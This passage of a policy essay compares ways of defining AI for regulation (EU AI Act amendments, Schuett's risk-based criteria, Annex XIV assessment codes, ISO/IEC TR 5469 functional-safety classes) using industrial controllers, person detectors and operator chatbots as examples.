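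Schuett disagrees in part. He argued in his comments on the EU's 2021 draft that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. Poretschkin's two credit scorecards are evidence against his claim. One was much more clearly AI than the other, but they ranked borrowers about equally well, so a person wrongly rejected by either would have suffered the same harm.

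The scorecards also illustrate the second argument, about evasion. If duties depend on technique, a developer can avoid them by choosing the variables by hand, without making anyone safer. Duties based on use would still apply after that change.

But makers can relabel uses too, for example by calling a controller an optimiser. The European Union addressed this in both the articles and the recitals of the Digital Omnibus. Under new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation and similar purposes are not safety components. Article 6(1b) overrides this exemption if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, so an optimiser whose failure could burst a vessel is a safety component.

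Article 6(1b) doesn't mention property, although the general definition of a safety component does. An optimiser that could wreck an expensive compressor but couldn't injure anyone may therefore be exempt.

The AI Act is only partly consistent with the argument that equal harm should bring equal duties. It covers a boiler whose shutdown system uses a neural network but not one whose shutdown system uses a hand-written rule, because only the first system counts as AI. Pressure-equipment law covers both boilers. Anyone who thinks technique should make no difference has a reason to prefer ordinary safety law to a law about AI.

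### Why technique still matters

Two systems that can cause the same harm may need very different evidence that they work. A technician can test the hand-written rule by raising the pressure past 12 bar and checking that the heat goes off, and a colleague can read the code, but neither method is enough for a neural network.

Suppose a factory wants 95% confidence that its person detector misses no more than one person in 10,000. If the true miss rate were exactly that high, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests would be

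(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 30,000, so the factory needs about 30,000 tests without a single miss. The tests have to be separate situations rather than successive frames of the same worker. The result holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and may not hold after the factory changes its lighting.

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) contrasts traditional software, which reviewers can check line by line, with learned systems, which form their own rules and may change with retraining. The researchers tried to certify an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces, using an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue provided a useful structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. Such an assessment may be worthwhile for a person detector,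 but not for a one-line rule.

Duties written for opaque models can be a poor fit for a simple controller used for a dangerous task. Duties written for decisions about people, such as a duty to prevent discrimination, can be too, because a valve controller makes no such decisions.

Tiering by application can also miss a weakness that comes from the technique. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the AI Act places a direct legal duty to be accurate only on high-risk systems. Language models tend to produce fluent mistakes, which are a problem in a control room, but this duty doesn't cover an operator chatbot unless it is high-risk.

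### Proportionality and standards

Those who think duties should follow use can reply that the AI Act already adjusts its duties to the technique. Under Article 10(6), a high-risk system that doesn't involve training a model has to meet the data-quality rules only for its test data. If a predictive controller with a physics-based model were a high-risk AI system, its maker could rely on this provision. If a vendor had fitted the model to data from step tests, the rules would probably cover that data too.

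The Act also contains proportionality clauses. *Position* (2025), a paper on removing the influence of specific data from trained models, quotes Article 9's requirement for "appropriate and targeted" risk-management measures. The remaining risk must be acceptable but need not be zero. The maker of a simple shutdown system can therefore argue that a short analysis and a few tests are enough.

Article 17 is less helpful because it scales quality management requirements to the size of the company rather than the complexity of the product. A twenty-person firm that makes an opaque person detector gets some allowance, while a multinational that makes a simple controller gets none. The smaller firm must still maintain the same level of protection. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on applying the Act proportionately alongside product law.

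Technical standards are the better reply, at least in principle. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that EU legislators set essential requirements and leave the details to standards bodies and industry experts. Those experts can write different tests for a threshold rule and a neural network, and both tests can satisfy the same article.

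Most of these standards don't exist yet, and the amended Article 43(3) makes them more important. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use harmonised standards to avoid an outside assessment only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If gaps remain when the duties start in August 2028, a manufacturer may in practice have to hire an outside body.

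### What capability adds

The EU relies on capability for language models, which have no single use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the test, under which a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by technical methods such as benchmarks. Exceeding the threshold for training computation only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

General ability is a bad measure of how dangerous a system is in an industrial plant. It is more useful to ask whether the system can act without anyone's approval. Schuett proposes this as one of the capabilities that a law could name.

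### Schuett's case for dropping the term "AI"

Schuett argues that policymakers should use the term "AI" to set the scope of a law only if they can define it well enough for legal purposes. He finds that no existing definition is good enough. Most cover harmless systems, such as programs that play games, and some also leave out dangerous ones. For example, if AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a driverless car that can't reliably spot pedestrians may not qualify. He thinks a better definition is unlikely, because one word has to cover systems with very different risks.

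One objection is that courts cope with vague words in many laws. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is near the extreme end. Leaving the definition to judges wouldn't solve the problem, since they would have to find a workable one themselves.

He would have legislators start with the risk they want to reduce, then name the designs, uses or capabilities that cause it. Each of these criteria has faults when used alone. For instance, a definition based only on the capability to move physical objects would cover both industrial robots and vending machines, though their risks are very different. He therefore recommends combining criteria, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

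Combining criteria has a drawback that Schuett doesn't discuss much. He thinks a definition based on design, use or capability alone would leave out some systems that need regulation, and each added condition leaves out more. Police could avoid the law in his example by buying a face-recognition system trained in another way. Legislators could add more combinations, but they would have a long list to keep up to date.

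A rule in Schuett's style might cover controllers that use reinforcement learning, run processes that could injure people, and act without human approval. It would sensibly cover the controller at ENEOS once it ran the column itself, but not while operators still typed in its recommendations. It would exclude PID loops and predictive controllers without anyone having to decide whether they "infer".

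However, the duty would not cover a neural network trained to copy operators' past valve moves, because that is supervised learning. Such a network could be just as hard to test. A drafter could close the gap by writing "machine learning" instead, but then lawyers would again argue about whether regression counts.

The same rule would not cover a chatbot that only advises plant operators, though it might need to if the plant let the chatbot change setpoints by itself. A second rule could cover language models that advise the operators of hazardous processes. This rule would be precise and would not affect ordinary users of ChatGPT, but it would not cover an old-fashioned expert system that recommended the wrong valve. "Software that advises operators" would therefore be a better definition. Specifying the use is nearly enough to set the scope of this rule, and naming the technique mainly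 creates a gap.

In both tests, Schuett's method gives clearer answers than the AI Act's definition, but it needs a separate rule for each risk. That makes it better suited to narrow statutes, such as Colorado's 2026 act on decisions about people, than to a general law that also has to cover products not yet invented.

### The return of technique in Annex XIV

EU legislators removed the 2021 list of techniques from the definition of AI, but in 2026 the Omnibus added a new list for another purpose. The new list, Annex XIV, gives codes to types of AI system. An outside body that wants to assess high-risk AI must state which codes it is applying for. According to recital 43, the codes should ensure that these bodies are competent to examine the systems they receive.

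One set of codes covers the product laws and another covers biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. A third set covers technology:

- symbolic AI, expert systems, and systems based on search and optimisation
- machine learning, with separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, images and video, and systems that learn from their environment
- generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models
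- emerging technologies, including AI agents

A learned shutdown function in pressure equipment would need a body with the code for that product law and a suitable machine-learning code, but it isn't obvious which machine-learning code applies. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator, which suggests the code for learning from an environment. In use, though, it may be a fixed network that reads temperatures and pressures, which suggests the code for signals or the one for structured data. A body could avoid the problem by qualifying for all three codes.

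Annex XIV gives a code to AI systems "based on search and optimisation", so legislators evidently assumed that some optimisers are AI. This doesn't prove that a predictive controller fitted by regression is AI, but it counts against a broad reading of the Commission's exclusion for optimisation. The annex is part of the Act, while the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

The codes don't change a maker's duties and matter only when an outside body examines the system. The operator chatbot belongs in the generative group but will rarely need an outside examination. The person-detection stop has no product code, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the relevant part of the Act. Its examiners work under the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rule on machine learning.

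This is a safer way to use a list of techniques than the 2021 draft's, which used its list to define AI and so could have left new systems outside the law once the list went out of date. When Annex XIV goes out of date, systems still have the same duties while the Commission updates the codes.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469

Engineers have their own way of combining technique with use. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published the technical report TR 5469 in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. Its subject is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It sorts AI by how closely it is involved in a safety function:

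- A1: the AI is part of the safety system and can make its decisions automatically.
- A2: the AI is part of the safety system but can't make its decisions, for example because it only does diagnostics.
- B1 and B2: engineers use the AI only while developing the safety system, with or without automated decisions in the resulting function.
- C: the AI isn't part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
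- D: the AI isn't part of the safety function, and enough separation keeps it from having any effect.

The report then combines these usage levels with three classes of technology. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I. Class II needs extra methods, such as additional testing, but suitable ones exist. For Class III, no methods are yet known that would reduce the risk enough. At level D, the existing approach to reducing risk is enough for any class, because the AI can't interfere with the protection.

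The class depends on what engineers can verify, so a model that software derived from data can still be Class I if they can analyse and check the resulting numbers. In the tank example, an engineer can check the figure of half a degree per point of valve opening against the plant, so that model could well be Class I. TR 5469 therefore handles the predictive controller better than the Commission's guidelines do, because its classes don't depend on whether the controller is "really" AI.

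The person-detection stop is similar to one of the report's examples, a warehouse robot that uses cameras and a neural network to estimate distances and makes a protective stop if something is too close. The report puts the network at level A1 and in Class II. Recognising a person is harder to specify than measuring a distance, but the report classifies a network that detects pedestrians for a car the same way, so the stop is probably A1 and Class II too. Its maker would have to show, among other things, that the training images match the factory and that small disturbances to an image don't change the result.

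The operator chatbot is at level C or D if the plant has independent trips. In a similar case, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed a system to help operators fuelling a ship with hydrogen, described in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. If hydrogen leaks, one part of the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts where the gas will spread and estimates how certain that forecast is. A separate conventional system shuts everything down when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig and colleagues chose level D because a fault in the AI can't disable the shutdown.

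That reasoning also puts the chatbot at level D, but level C seems more accurate for both systems. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The hydrogen system is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, and bad advice from a chatbot could make shutdowns more frequent. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If it has to act once a year, there will be an accident every 1,000 years on average. If bad advice raises that to ten times a year, there will be one every 100 years, even though the interlock is as reliable as before.

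The difference matters because a large language model is probably Class III. At level D the plant could use it with existing safety methods, but at level C the report identifies no adequate methods. A plant that wants a chatbot would therefore have to show that operators check its advice well enough to keep it from affecting the interlocks.

TR 5469 gives guidance but doesn't set requirements. DIN, the German standards organisation, says the first part of TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, will set them. The comment period on a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues described the standard as still under development.

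### Three complaints about AI law in industry

Industry advocates who object to AI laws often combine three complaints that each need a different remedy: the definition is too broad, a system is in the wrong tier, and manufacturers have to go through the same assessment twice.

The EU's 2021 draft is the best evidence of an overly broad definition, because it could cover a PID loop based on the software that tuned it. NIST's definition and CISA's guidance still cover conventional controllers, and Texas's definition may too. But a broad definition with no duties attached does little harm unless someone copies it into a contract or a new law. The Bulgarian phone-billing case suggests that the definition often isn't decisive, since the customer's claim would probably fail even if the billing software were AI. The Commission's guidelines support a slightly different complaint, that the definition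 is unclear.

Most of the evidence about systems placed in the wrong tier comes from the EU's high-risk rules, which put some systems too high and others too low. Before the Omnibus, an AI safety component could become high-risk just because the product around it needed an outside assessment for radio interference. New Article 6(1c) ends this where the interference doesn't affect health and safety. A machine-learned shutdown system on a butadiene column, however, may escape the high-risk category. Montana's exemptions also put some systems in too low a tier, including a chatbot that advises the operator of a dam. A narrower definition of AI wouldn't correct any of these mistakes, and it could make the last two worse.

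Of the laws compared here, only the EU's product rules support the complaint about duplication, and machinery was the main example. They support it only partly, because the AI Act already provided for a single approval procedure. For products still under both laws, the Commission must now ask for standards that help manufacturers comply with both at once. Moving machinery to its own law also addressed duplication, but it left the person-detection stop in the high-risk category. Siemens chief executive Roland Busch's complaint that the EU treats industrial AI like consumer applications is about risk tiers, so the move didn't resolve it.
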